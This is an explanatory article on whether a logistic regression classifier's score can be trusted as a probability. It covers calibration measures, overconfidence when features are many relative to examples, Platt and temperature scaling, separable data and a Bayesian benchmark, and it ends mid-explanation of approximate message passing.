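# Whether the logistic score of a classifier is a reliable confidence measure

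## What the logistic score is and three ways to test it

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of numbers called features, such as the word counts of an email or a patient's age and blood pressure. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the products and a constant, and picks a class based on whether the total is positive or negative. Logistic regression, the most common method of this kind, also converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Banks, hospitals and social scientists often use logistic regression, and most of them read that number as a probability.

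Teaching material encourages readers to treat the score as a measure of confidence. In Google's *Logistic regression*, a spam filter's output of 0.932 "implies a 93.2% probability that the email is spam". *Probability calibration*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, says users can treat the score as a confidence level if the classifier is well calibrated, and that logistic regression is more likely than other methods to be well calibrated without further treatment. How far this supports trusting the score depends on what "calibrated" means and how training sets the weights.

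### From features to score

With d features x₁ to x_d, weights w₁ to w_d and a constant b (the intercept, or bias), the classifier first computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

This sum is the pre-activation, or logit. The sigmoid function then turns it into the logistic score:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Solving for the pre-activation z gives z = log(s / (1 − s)). So if the score s is a probability, z is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, and each weight is the amount the log-odds change when its feature increases by one. The score is always strictly between 0 and 1. A pre-activation of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 2.2 gives 0.9, and 4.6 gives 0.99.

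Google works an example with an intercept of 1 and weights of 2, −1 and 5. An input with features 0, 10 and 2 has z = 1 + 0 − 10 + 10 = 1, and its score is 0.731. Now take an input whose features are all zero. Its pre-activation is just the intercept, which is also 1, so it gets 0.731 as well. The two inputs have little in common, but the sum discards everything about them except the total. (This will matter below.)

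The sigmoid guarantees only that a score such as 0.731 lies between 0 and 1. Any reason to treat that score as a probability has to come from how the weights were trained.

### The case for trusting the score

Training looks for weights that make the logistic loss small. For an example with label y, either 1 or 0, the loss is

−y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s).

A score of 0.731 gives a log loss of 0.31 if the label is 1 and 1.31 if it is 0. Confident mistakes give a much larger loss, such as 4.6 for a score of 0.99 on an input with label 0.

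Let q be the true probability that an input with a particular set of features has label 1. If all such inputs get the score s, their expected loss is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s). The derivative with respect to s is (s − q) / (s(1 − s)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest at s = q. With q = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.500 for a score of 0.8 and 0.545 for an overconfident score of 0.9.

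If the true log-odds are a linear function of the features, a single set of weights gives s = q for every input. These true weights minimise the expected loss. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) starts from this classical result.

Training uses the average loss over n examples because it has no access to the expected loss. When d stays fixed and n grows, the difference between the two shrinks to zero. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, give the textbook theorem that the fitted weights scatter around the true ones in a bell curve whose width shrinks like 1/√n, so four times the data halves the typical error. Since the sigmoid is continuous, the scores also converge to the true probabilities.

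The argument assumes that the log-odds are linear in the features and that examples vastly outnumber features. The first assumption can fail even in simple cases. For example, a disease might strike people with low or high values of some blood marker more often than those in the middle, with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 at marker values −1, 0 and 1, all equally common. A logistic classifier with the marker as its only feature has to fit a single slope. By symmetry the best slope is zero, so everyone gets a score of 0.6. More data would only bring the fitted slope closer to zero.

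### An exact match on the training data

One guarantee needs neither premise. The derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the weight w_j is (s − y)x_j. At the minimum of the total loss these derivatives add up to zero, so for every feature j

Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0,

where i runs over the training examples. The intercept behaves like a weight on a feature that always equals 1, and for that feature the equation reduces to Σ sᵢ = Σ yᵢ. If 300 of 1,000 training emails are spam, the scores on those emails average exactly 0.3.

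Actuaries call this the balance property and value it highly because it makes the prices in a fitted model add up to the losses in the data. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) explains that if the features include a yes-or-no indicator for each category of some variable, the scores also match the labels on average within every category. The equations assume a fit without a penalty on the weights. A penalty adds a term to the equation for each weight it applies to.

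The balance property is weak evidence that the score is trustworthy. Wüthrich (2026) points out in *The Balance Property* that the process behind the data is "completely irrelevant" to the theorem, which concerns only the fitting procedure. If every label were replaced with a coin toss and the classifier refitted, the scores would match the new labels on average just as perfectly.

Suppose a postcode has three training examples, two of them with label 1. If postcode indicators are the only features, the fitted score for that postcode is 2/3. Even if the true probability there is 1/2, two out of three could easily occur by chance, and the classifier will then give every new resident a score of 2/3. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore call comparing the average score with the average label irrelevant on the data used to develop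 the model, but highly relevant on other data.

### When features are not few

The second premise, that examples vastly outnumber features, is a statement about a limit, and there is more than one limit to take. For a data set with 4,000 examples and 800 features, the classical theory keeps the number of features at 800 while the number of examples grows. In the proportional regime, both grow together so that there are always five examples per feature. More generally, n, d and the number N of fitted weights all go to infinity at fixed ratios (for plain logistic regression, N is just d, or d + 1 with the intercept). This preserves how thinly the examples are spread over the features, which the classical limit loses.

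The error in the score behaves differently depending on whether d stays fixed or grows in proportion to n. Bai and colleagues note that when d is fixed, the score at any given level is about as likely to be too high as too low, and the error shrinks like 1/√n. In the proportional regime, scores are systematically too extreme.

The fit breaks down completely when the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some set of weights makes z positive for every example with label 1 and negative for every example with label 0. Doubling those weights doubles every pre-activation, which moves every score closer to its label and lowers the loss. Because this can be repeated indefinitely, the loss has no minimum, and fitting makes the weights grow without bound and pushes the scores toward 0 and 1 whatever the true probabilities are. The same problem can affect a single weight. If all the training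 examples in one postcode have label 1, the weight on that postcode grows without bound even when the labels overlap in the rest of the data.

Data can be separable even when the features don't predict the labels. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, computed the value of d/n above which data with normally distributed features become separable. With random coin-toss labels, the data are almost surely separable when d/n exceeds one half, in the limit of large n and d. The threshold drops to about 0.255 if 90 percent of the labels belong to one class, and it approaches zero as the labels depend more strongly on the features.

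### Calibration and its measurement

To check a score against reality one has to group inputs, because a single input has a label of 0 or 1 and never 0.8. The natural group is all inputs with the same score. A classifier has perfect calibration at level p if, among the inputs with score p, a fraction p have label 1. The gap at level p is

p − (fraction with label 1 among inputs with score p).

If a classifier gives many inputs a score of 0.9 and 80 percent of them have label 1, the gap at 0.9 is 0.1. For scores above one half, a positive gap means the classifier is overconfident and a negative gap means it is underconfident. Below one half the signs swap, so an overconfident classifier might give a score of 0.1 where the frequency of label 1 is 0.2.

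The calibration error is the absolute gap between score and frequency, averaged over all inputs. Taking the absolute value prevents gaps of opposite sign from cancelling. Suppose half the inputs get a score of 0.9 with a frequency of 0.8, and the other half get 0.1 with a frequency of 0.2. The average score and the average label are both 0.5, so comparing them would not reveal the calibration error of 0.1.

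In practice scores are continuous and hardly any two inputs share one exactly, so researchers put them in bins. The expected calibration error, or ECE, in the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, divides the range of scores into M equal intervals and computes

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |average score in bin m − observed frequency in bin m|,

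where nₘ counts the inputs in bin m and n here counts all the inputs in the test. With 60 inputs in a bin that averages 0.9 against a frequency of 0.8, and 40 in a bin that averages 0.3 against 0.25, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. (Guo and colleagues use the score of whichever class the model picks, and compare it with accuracy.) A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with score along the bottom and frequency up the side. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. Overconfidence shows as a curve below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left. The diagram hides how many inputs each bin holds, which is why scikit-learn prints a histogram underneath.

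ECE is less precise than its two or three decimal places suggest. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one that always has label 0 and one that always has label 1. If both get a score of 0.5, the calibration error is zero. If the scores change to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, the error rises to 0.499, because the two inputs no longer share a score. Binning doesn't fix this. With an odd number of bins, both scores fall in the middle bin and the ECE is zero, but with an even number they fall in different bins and the ECE is nearly one half. Real classifiers are rarely this extreme, but a small difference in ECE between two of them may be partly due to the choice of bins.

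### Right on average, right for the individual, stable

Calibration is the first of three tests, and for many purposes it's the one that matters. Gopalan and Hu imagine someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who loses 0.1 by carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. If they know the true probability of rain, they should carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. If they see only a calibrated forecast, applying the same rule to the forecast is still the best they can do. This holds for any other losses too, although the threshold depends on the losses.

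Calibration doesn't guarantee that a score is the true probability for a particular input. The standard counterexample is a predictor that ignores the features and gives everyone the base rate, the overall frequency of label 1. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, uses it to separate calibration from accuracy. Everyone gets the same score, and the frequency of label 1 among them is the base rate, so the calibration gap is zero. The logistic classifier that gave everyone 0.6 in the blood-marker example was such a predictor. It was perfectly calibrated even though 0.6 was the wrong probability for every person.

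A less calibrated forecast can be more useful than a better calibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a constant 50 percent rain forecast with one that is almost always right about whether it will rain, but on rare days gives 49 percent when the true rate is 51, or the reverse. Only the second forecast has calibration error, but no decision-maker does worse by using it, whatever the stakes. The usual measurements can favor the less useful forecast. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A constant forecast of 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Without binning, the true probabilities themselves have an ECE of about 0.48, because no two are the same and each is compared with a single label of 0 or 1.

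The second test is whether the score equals the true probability for each input. Van Calster and colleagues call this strong calibration, the strictest of their four levels, and describe it as "utopic" because the score must match the true frequency for every combination of features. Mean calibration requires only that the average score match the overall observed frequency. Weak calibration also requires that scores are not, overall, too extreme or too close to the average. Moderate calibration requires that the observed frequency match the score at every score level.

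*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) shows that a calibrated classifier can still give individual patients the wrong probability. For example, a classifier gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60 percent of them have cancer. But everybody in one half of the group could have cancer, compared with 20 percent in the other half. The score would then differ from the true probability by 0.4 for every patient. The average squared difference between score and label in this group is 0.24, and none of it comes from miscalibration. The variance of the true probabilities among patients with the same score, which the paper calls the grouping loss, accounts for 0.16. The remaining 0.08 comes from chance, which no classifier could remove. A linear classifier can have grouping loss because it gives the same score to every input with the same weighted sum, like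 the two inputs that both scored 0.731.

The second test generally can't be run outside simulations, because we observe only labels, not true probabilities. Labeled data can still show that a score fails it. Suppose we split the inputs that score 0.7 into two regions by their features, and the frequencies are 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. The score is then wrong for at least some of those inputs. Equal frequencies would be much weaker evidence that the score passes, because a finer split might still show a difference.

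The third test is whether a classifier from another training run would give the same input the same score. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) defines instability as the difference between the model's output and that of an alternative model trained on another data set of similar size from the same population. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measure this for each patient in two ways. The first is the width of the interval that holds the middle 95 percent of the patient's scores across many retrained models. The second is the flip rate, the share of pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of a decision threshold. If seven of ten models put a patient above the threshold and three put the patient below,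 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 47 percent.

Miller and Blume also distinguish the spread caused by different training data from the spread caused by different random numbers during training on the same data. Logistic regression has almost none of the second kind, because its loss has a single minimum and a solver run to convergence reaches it every time, unless the data are separable. The spread between logistic learners therefore comes mostly from differences in their training examples.

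Neither stability nor calibration guarantees the other. The base-rate predictor is perfectly stable if every learner knows the base rate, and nearly so if each estimates it from a large sample. But a calibrated score can be unstable. For example, suppose there are two independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and the training procedure keeps only one, chosen at random. The true probability is 0.9 when both features are present, 0.5 when one is, and 0.1 when neither is. (The log-odds are exactly linear in the features, with an intercept of −2.2 and two weights of 2.2.) A learner gives 0.7 when the feature it kept is present and 0.3 when it is absent, and is perfectly calibrated whichever feature it kept. On an input with only the first feature, a learner that kept the first gives 0.7 and one that kept the second gives 0.3, while the true probability is 0.5. The two learners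 predict different classes on half of all inputs, and a reliability diagram of either one would not show this disagreement.

If every learner gives the true probability, every learner is calibrated and they all agree. So when two learners give the same input different scores, at most one of them can be right. This makes the third test useful, because it needs retraining but no new labels, and a large spread is enough to refute the individual reading. Agreement can't confirm that reading, though, as the base-rate predictor shows.

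### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

If the gaps follow a regular pattern, one can try to correct the scores afterwards without touching the weights. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, replaces the score σ(z), with σ standing for the sigmoid, by

σ(az + c).

Platt scaling chooses a slope a and an intercept c by minimising the logistic loss on labelled data. It is in effect a second logistic regression with the pre-activation z as its only feature. A slope below 1 means the original scores were too extreme. Temperature scaling refits only the slope. It divides z by a number T, the temperature, so it is the special case with a = 1/T and c = 0 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

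In the running example, lowering a score of 0.9 to 0.8 takes a temperature of about 1.6, which also lowers 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.6 to 0.56. A pre-activation of zero stays at zero, so the predicted classes don't change. Platt's intercept can change them by moving scores across one half.

Either method should use data separate from the training data. According to scikit-learn, a classifier does better on examples it has already seen, so a correction learned from them leaves scores too close to 0 and 1. For an unpenalised logistic regression, Platt scaling on the training data returns a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, which corrects nothing, because the weights were already chosen from all possible values, including every rescaled version of themselves.

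Both methods are aimed at the first test. They map each score to a new score, so inputs that shared a score before still share one afterward. In Google's example, the input with features 0, 10 and 2 and the input with all zeros will still get the same score, whatever slope and intercept Platt scaling finds.

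## Theory for one classifier without a penalty: why the score is too extreme

Training can fail to recover the true probabilities even when the true log-odds are exactly linear in the features. Sur and Candès simulated this with 4,000 examples and 800 independent, normally distributed features. They scaled the true weights so that the true pre-activation had a variance of 5 across inputs. About 95 percent of the true probabilities then lie between 0.011 and 0.989, so the labels are only partly predictable from the features.

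Sur and Candès found that the fitted weights scattered around 1.499 times the true ones, so a weight that should be 10 came out near 15 on average. The classical theory, which students often learn is valid with five or ten examples per feature, predicts that the fitted weights scatter around the true ones. The scatter was also wider than the theory predicts. In a variant where half the true weights were zero, the fitted values of those weights had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the classical formula gives 2.66.

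Larger weights produce larger pre-activations, which push the scores toward 0 and 1. In the simulation, many inputs with a true probability above one half got scores close to 1 although their labels were far from certain. The inflation factor depends only on the ratio d/n and the variance of the true pre-activation, and it grows with both. With ten examples per feature instead of five, the factor drops to 1.168.

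### Where the inflation comes from

Every training example pulls the fit toward its own label. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, write this pull as an equation. Let t be the pre-activation of a training example with label y, and let v be roughly what the example would have got from a classifier fitted without it. For normally distributed features, in the proportional regime,

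t = v − λ₀ (σ(t) − y),

where λ₀ is a positive number that all the examples share. (It has nothing to do with the strength of a penalty, since there is none here.) If the label is 1, the bracket is negative and t is larger than v. If the label is 0, t is smaller.

With ten examples per feature and a variance of 5, Sur and Candès compute λ₀ as 0.96. Suppose a training example has label 0 and a score of 0.8, which corresponds to a pre-activation of 1.39. If the classifier had been fitted without this example, the pre-activation would have been 1.39 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 2.15, a score of 0.90. The training score therefore understates the classifier's error on this example. Fitting moves every other training example's score toward its label in the same way, so the labels look easier to predict than they are. Larger weights fit better when labels are easier to predict, so the fitted weights are too large.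 As d/n goes to zero, so does λ₀, and the classical theory holds again.

### Estimating the inflation from one data set

We can compute d/n from the data set, but the variance of the true pre-activation depends on the unknown true weights. Sur and Candès estimate this variance with a method they call ProbeFrontier, which draws smaller and smaller random subsets of the data until about half of them are linearly separable. The ratio of features to examples at that point depends on the variance in a known way, so they can compute the variance from it. In the example where the true factor is 1.499, ProbeFrontier gave 1.511.

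ProbeFrontier is slow because it checks many subsets for separability. *SLOE* (Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the equations in terms of the variance of the *fitted* pre-activation on new inputs, which is easier to estimate. This variance can't be measured directly on the training inputs, because each one has pulled the fit toward its own label. Refitting without each example in turn, and recording the pre-activation of the example left out, avoids this problem. SLOE approximates all n refits with a one-step correction to a single fit. It was at least ten times faster than ProbeFrontier at every sample size tested, and about a hundred times faster above 3,000 examples.

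Yadlowsky and colleagues applied SLOE to a heart disease data set with 136 training examples and 20 features, and estimated an inflation factor of 1.40. Dividing the pre-activation by 1.40 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.96. For one patient outside the training data, the standard 90 percent interval for the probability of disease lay entirely above 0.998, but the patient didn't have the disease. Their simulations are stronger evidence than a single patient. In the simulations, the standard 90 percent intervals missed the true probability too often when there were fewer than about 20 examples per feature.

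Medical researchers without spare data usually use the bootstrap. They draw n examples with replacement from the data, refit, and measure how much better the new classifier does on its own sample than on the original data. They then subtract this difference from the original classifier's performance on its training data. Park and Lee prove that in the proportional regime this correction can stay biased however many bootstrap samples one draws. Each sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, so five examples per feature become about three distinct ones, and the refitted classifier behaves differently from the original.

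The bias can be large. If the features carry hardly any information about the label and d/n is small, Platt scaling on new data would find a slope near 0, which amounts to ignoring the score. But the bootstrap estimate of that slope is about one half.

### The length-and-angle formula

To assess calibration, we need the frequency of label 1 among all inputs with a given score, which the inflation factor for the weights doesn't give on its own. Bai and colleagues derive this frequency exactly when the features are independent standard normal variables and the true log-odds are a linear function of the features with no intercept.

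Write w\* for the vector of true weights, w for the fitted vector, |w\*| and |w| for their lengths, and θ for the angle between them. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points in the direction of w. The fitted pre-activation of an input x is |w| times the component of x along u. A score of p means that the fitted pre-activation equals logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), so the component of x along u must be

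logit(p) / |w|.

Because the features are independent standard normal variables, the component of x in any direction perpendicular to u is also standard normal and is independent of the score.

Now split the true weights in the same way. They have a part of length |w\*| cos θ along u and a part of length |w\*| sin θ perpendicular to it. The true pre-activation of an input with score p is therefore

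(|w\*| / |w|) cos θ · logit(p) + |w\*| sin θ · Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The sigmoid of this is the input's true probability. Averaging over Z gives the frequency of label 1 at score p:

E[ σ( (|w\*| / |w|) cos θ · logit(p) + |w\*| sin θ · Z ) ].

The formula holds for any fitted vector, whatever procedure produced it. Training matters only through the length of w and its angle to w\*.

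The average has no closed form, but there is a good approximation. The sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable, for which such averages are easy to compute. Matching the slopes of the two curves at zero gives

E[ σ(m + vZ) ] ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv²/8) ).

So averaging over Z has nearly the same effect as dividing the mean log-odds by a number greater than 1.

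Suppose the true weights have length 2, the fitted weights have length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8 (about 37 degrees). A score of 0.9 means a fitted pre-activation of 2.20. The mean of the true pre-activation is (2/3) × 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.17, and its standard deviation is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The square root is 1.25, and 1.17 / 1.25 = 0.94. The sigmoid of 0.94 is about 0.72. So only about 72 percent of inputs with a score of 0.9 have label 1, and the classifier is overconfident by about 0.18.

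This gap arises because the fitted weights are too long and point in the wrong direction. Either error alone makes the classifier overconfident. If the weights had length 3 but pointed in exactly the right direction, the frequency at a score of 0.9 would be 0.81. If they had the correct length of 2 but were still off by 37 degrees, it would be 0.80.

Excess length in the weight vector multiplies every pre-activation by the same factor. A wrong direction puts some weight on irrelevant features and too little on relevant ones. When an input has a high score, part of that score probably comes from the irrelevant features, so its true log-odds are on average closer to zero than the fitted log-odds.

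The error in direction also determines how well the score does on the second test, which is whether it is right for an individual input. In the illustration, the true log-odds of inputs with a score of 0.9 have a standard deviation of 1.2. About a third of these inputs have a true probability outside the range 0.49 to 0.91.

Sur and Candès's constants determine the length and the angle for their simulations. The table shows the formula's results for these values alongside the classical limit.

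| Examples per feature | Length of true weights | Length of fitted weights | Angle | Frequency at score 0.9 | Frequency at score 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (classical) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0° | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 2.82 | 22° | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 3.97 | 32° | 0.69 | 0.85 |

With five examples per feature, an input whose score implies a 1 percent chance of belonging to the other class actually has a 15 percent chance on average. The predicted classes are affected much less than the scores. In a simulation of the same size, Yadlowsky and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.70, compared with the 0.77 that the true weights would have reached.

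### Unbiased weights still give an overconfident score

The obvious remedy is to divide the fitted weights by the inflation factor. Sur and Candès did this with their estimate of 1.511, and the corrected scores were centred on the true probabilities. However, the formula shows that the corrected scores are still too extreme. Dividing by 1.499 shortens the fitted weights from 3.97 to 2.65, which is still longer than the true weights' 2.24, and leaves the angle between the fitted and true weights at 32 degrees. Among inputs with a corrected score of 0.9, the frequency of label 1 is about 0.78.

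Both results are right, because they average over different things. Sur and Candès's correction averages over training sets for a fixed input. The corrected pre-activation is too high for some training sets and too low for others, and these errors balance. Calibration averages over the inputs that receive a given score. If an input scores 0.9, an error is more likely to have raised its score than lowered it, so the errors among such inputs don't balance.

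A classifier whose weight vector points in a somewhat wrong direction is calibrated only if that vector is shorter than the true one. In the illustration with a cosine of 0.8, the right length is about 1.28, while the true vector has length 2. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) calls the uncorrected score "grossly mis-calibrated" and corrects it by estimating the angle between the two vectors.

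### Overconfident at every level

Bai and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. If n and d grow with d/n fixed at a small enough value, the gap at level p converges to a positive number for every p between 0.5 and 1. By symmetry, scores below one half are too low. In this limit, the classifier is therefore overconfident at every score except one half, so no range of underconfident scores offsets the overconfident ones.

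When d/n is small, the gap is approximately C_p · d/n, where C_p depends on the level p and on the length of the true weights. For the logistic score their result can be written as

C_p = A · p(1 − p) · logit(p) + ½ B · p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

A and B are positive, and both terms are positive whenever p is above one half. Among inputs with the same score, the true log-odds have a mean of about 1 − A · d/n times the fitted log-odds and a variance of B · d/n.

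For true weights of length 1, A is about 5.9 and B about 4.8, so C_p is about 1.25 at a score of 0.7, 1.34 at 0.9 and 0.29 at 0.99. With 100 examples per feature, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a frequency of about 0.887, a difference few users would notice. With 20 examples per feature, the same approximation gives a frequency of 0.83.

The calibration error over all inputs is also proportional to d/n when d/n is small. Bai and colleagues compare this with an earlier general bound, which implied only that the error is at most of order √(d/n) and did not determine its sign. At 100 examples per feature, d/n is 0.01, while √(d/n) is 0.1.

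The classical theory, with d fixed, gives errors of either sign, and it isn't wrong. Write the fitted weights as w = w\* + e, where e is the estimation error. The squared length of w is

|w|² = |w\*|² + 2 w\*·e + |e|².

Each of the d components of e is typically of order 1/√n. The middle term is then also of order 1/√n, and it is about as likely to be negative as positive. The last term is a sum of d squares, each of order 1/n, so it is always positive and of order d/n.

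With 10,000 examples and 4 features, the middle term is of order 0.01 and the last is of order 0.0004. Whether the fitted weights are too long or too short then depends on chance, and a given classifier may well be underconfident. With 1,000 features, the middle term stays at order 0.01, but the last grows to order 0.1, and the fitted weights are almost certainly too long. The inflation of the weights along the true direction adds another error of order d/n. The shift from chance to weights that are almost always too long happens roughly where d reaches √n, which is 100 features for 10,000 examples.

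The theorem assumes that the features are normally distributed, the true log-odds are linear, d/n is below a threshold that depends on the length of the true weights, and training doesn't penalise large weights. A penalty that shortens the weights without turning them much further from the true weights' direction would reduce the gap.

### How the shape of the sigmoid matters

Bai and colleagues also asked whether maximum likelihood is always overconfident when the model is correct. They replaced the sigmoid with other increasing functions that run from 0 to 1 and are symmetric about one half, and changed the training loss to match. The labels came from the same function, so the true weights still minimised the expected loss.

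Whether the classifier is overconfident depends on the curvature of the function that maps pre-activations to probabilities. The true pre-activations of inputs with the same score scatter around their mean. Averaging the function over this scatter gives a lower frequency than its value at the mean where the function is concave (bends downward), and a higher one where it is convex (bends upward). Bai and colleagues prove that if the function is concave or has zero curvature at the pre-activation that corresponds to score p, the classifier is overconfident at p for all small d/n. The sigmoid is concave at every pre-activation above zero, so this result covers every score above one half.

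For underconfidence the function must be convex enough at that point to outweigh the shortfall in the mean log-odds. Bai and colleagues constructed a function, up to small adjustments for smoothness, that does this:

½ + (z − sin z) / (4π) for z between −2π and 2π,

with the value 0 below this range and 1 above it. The function is almost flat near z = 0 and then bends upward. With true weights of length 1, a classifier that uses it is underconfident for scores between 0.5 and about 0.51, and simulations confirmed this.

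The effect is weak, and nobody would choose this function in practice, but it shows that fitting by maximum likelihood doesn't always produce overconfidence. However, no function of this kind can be underconfident at every score above one half, because it can't exceed 1 and so has to bend downward somewhere.

### Tests on simulated and real inputs

To test the theorem, Bai and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 100 features, a true weight vector of length 1, and 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 or 400 examples, so the ratio of features to examples, d/n, ran from 0.01 to 0.25. For each size they generated five data sets, fitted the weights, and computed the calibration curve from the length and angle of the fitted vector. The classifier was overconfident at every ratio, and the gap grew with d/n. The average curves nearly matched the theoretical ones.

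This is good evidence that a theorem about infinitely many features also applies with 100, and that the overconfidence isn't limited to very small d/n. It can't show whether the result holds when the theorem's assumptions fail, because the features were normal and the log-odds linear by construction, and the curves came from the exact formula instead of from labels on new inputs.

In the other experiment, Bai and colleagues used the first five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They had 25,000 training images and 5,000 test images with 3,072 features each, or about eight training images per feature. They fitted multiclass logistic regression and compared the highest class score with the accuracy in each of ten bins. The classifier was overconfident, most visibly in the high-score bins.

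A wrong model could have caused this overconfidence, since the log-odds of the photographs' classes are surely not linear in the pixel values. Bai and colleagues therefore replaced the real labels with new ones drawn at random from the fitted classifier's probabilities. The linear model is exactly right for these pseudo-labels, while the inputs are still real images. A second classifier trained on the pseudo-labels was even more overconfident than the first.

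The pseudo-label experiment shows that estimation alone can cause overconfidence on inputs whose distribution is far from normal. It doesn't show how much of the overconfidence on the real labels comes from estimation. The two sets of labels may differ in how strongly they depend on the pixels, which also affects the inflation. The theorem also doesn't apply to this experiment, which has five classes instead of two.

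Other evidence suggests that normality isn't essential. Sur and Candès repeated their main simulation with features that take the values 0, 1 and 2, like the genetic variants in medical studies, and the fitted weights again scattered around 1.499 times the true ones. Park and Lee estimate performance from a single fit with a method that corrects for each training example's influence on the fit. They prove that it still works for some inputs that aren't normal, such as those that combine a fixed number of arbitrary features, like sex or blood type, with many normal ones. But they also construct inputs for which the method fails even in the limit, by multiplying each normal input by a random scale. The exact numbers for normal inputs therefore don't apply to every data set.

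### When the training data are separable

The inflation factor grows without bound as d/n approaches the threshold above which the data are linearly separable and the loss has no minimum.

The result then depends on the training algorithm. The usual one, gradient descent, starts from zero and repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study its behaviour with at least as many features as examples, where the data are always separable. The length of the weight vector goes to infinity, while its direction approaches the one with the largest margin, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes.

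In the length-and-angle formula, if the angle stays fixed and |w| goes to infinity, the first term inside the sigmoid vanishes, and the frequency at any fixed score p, even 0.9, goes to one half. Only the few inputs very close to the boundary get such scores. Almost all the others get a score close to 0 or 1, and among these the gap between score and frequency is the share of wrong predictions. If the classifier is right on 70 percent of new inputs, its calibration error therefore approaches 0.3.

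Wu and colleagues prove a related result for the stricter test. They show that the average squared difference between the score and the true class probability for each input stays above a positive constant as training continues. The logistic loss on new inputs goes to infinity because some predictions are wrong and their scores keep moving closer to 0 or 1.

In practice, the score for separable data depends on when training stops. If further training doubles the weights, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.988, although no predicted class changes. Stopping early can therefore make the score much more reliable. Wu and colleagues prove that for normally distributed inputs and linear log-odds, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time gives scores that approach the true probabilities as n grows, even with more features than examples. Their proof uses the unknown true weights to choose the stopping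 time, so it shows that a good stopping time exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

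## Theory with a penalty: the score against the true and the Bayesian probability

Stopping gradient descent early keeps the weights short as a side effect. A penalty does so directly. The most common one adds the squared length of the weight vector to the total training loss, so that fitting minimises

Σᵢ lossᵢ + (λ/2) |w|².

The strength λ determines how heavily the objective penalizes long weight vectors. For any λ above zero, the objective has a minimum even when the training data are separable, because beyond some point, lengthening the weight vector raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss.

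Whether a penalty makes the score trustworthy depends partly on how good any score can be. A finite training set doesn't determine the true weights, so some of the difference between the logistic score and the true probability is unavoidable. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) isolate this part by comparing the score with both the true probability and the best estimate of it that can be computed from the same training data.

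### A model with a computable best score

In suitable units, the features in their model are independent standard normal variables, and the true weight vector w\* has length 1 and a random direction. To produce a label, one adds normal noise with standard deviation τ to the true pre-activation w\*·x. The label is 1 if the sum is positive. The true probability is therefore

Φ(w\*·x / τ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Statisticians call this the probit model. Φ has nearly the same S-shape as the sigmoid but approaches 0 and 1 faster, so a logistic classifier fits a slightly wrong curve. The results hold in the proportional regime.

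A new label is hard to predict here because of the noise and because the classifier has to learn w\* from limited data. With τ = 0.5, the noise would make even somebody who knew w\* misclassify 14.8 percent of new inputs.

The Bayesian probability accounts for both. It starts from the distribution that w\* came from (the prior), updates the plausibility of each possible weight vector by how well it fits the training labels, and averages Φ(w·x / τ) over all of them, weighted by plausibility. Averaging outputs this way goes back at least to *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (MacKay, 1992), which argued that a classifier's output should come from such an average and not from the single most probable set of weights. MacKay called the result a "moderation" of the outputs. If the pre-activation of an input might be 1 or 3, the average of the two probabilities is closer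 to one half than the probability at 2, because the curve flattens out. MacKay proposed a simple approximation to the average and found that it improved performance.

Clarté and colleagues do not have to approximate the Bayesian probability, because the prior and the noise level in their model are exactly right. No other estimate from the training data has a lower expected error. Computing it requires knowing τ and the prior, which nobody knows for real data, so it serves here only as a benchmark and is not a recommended method.

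Computing it by sampling weight vectors at random is slow in high dimensions. Clarté and colleagues use an algorithm called approximate message passing instead. The algorithm keeps an estimate and a variance for every weight, and repeats three steps:

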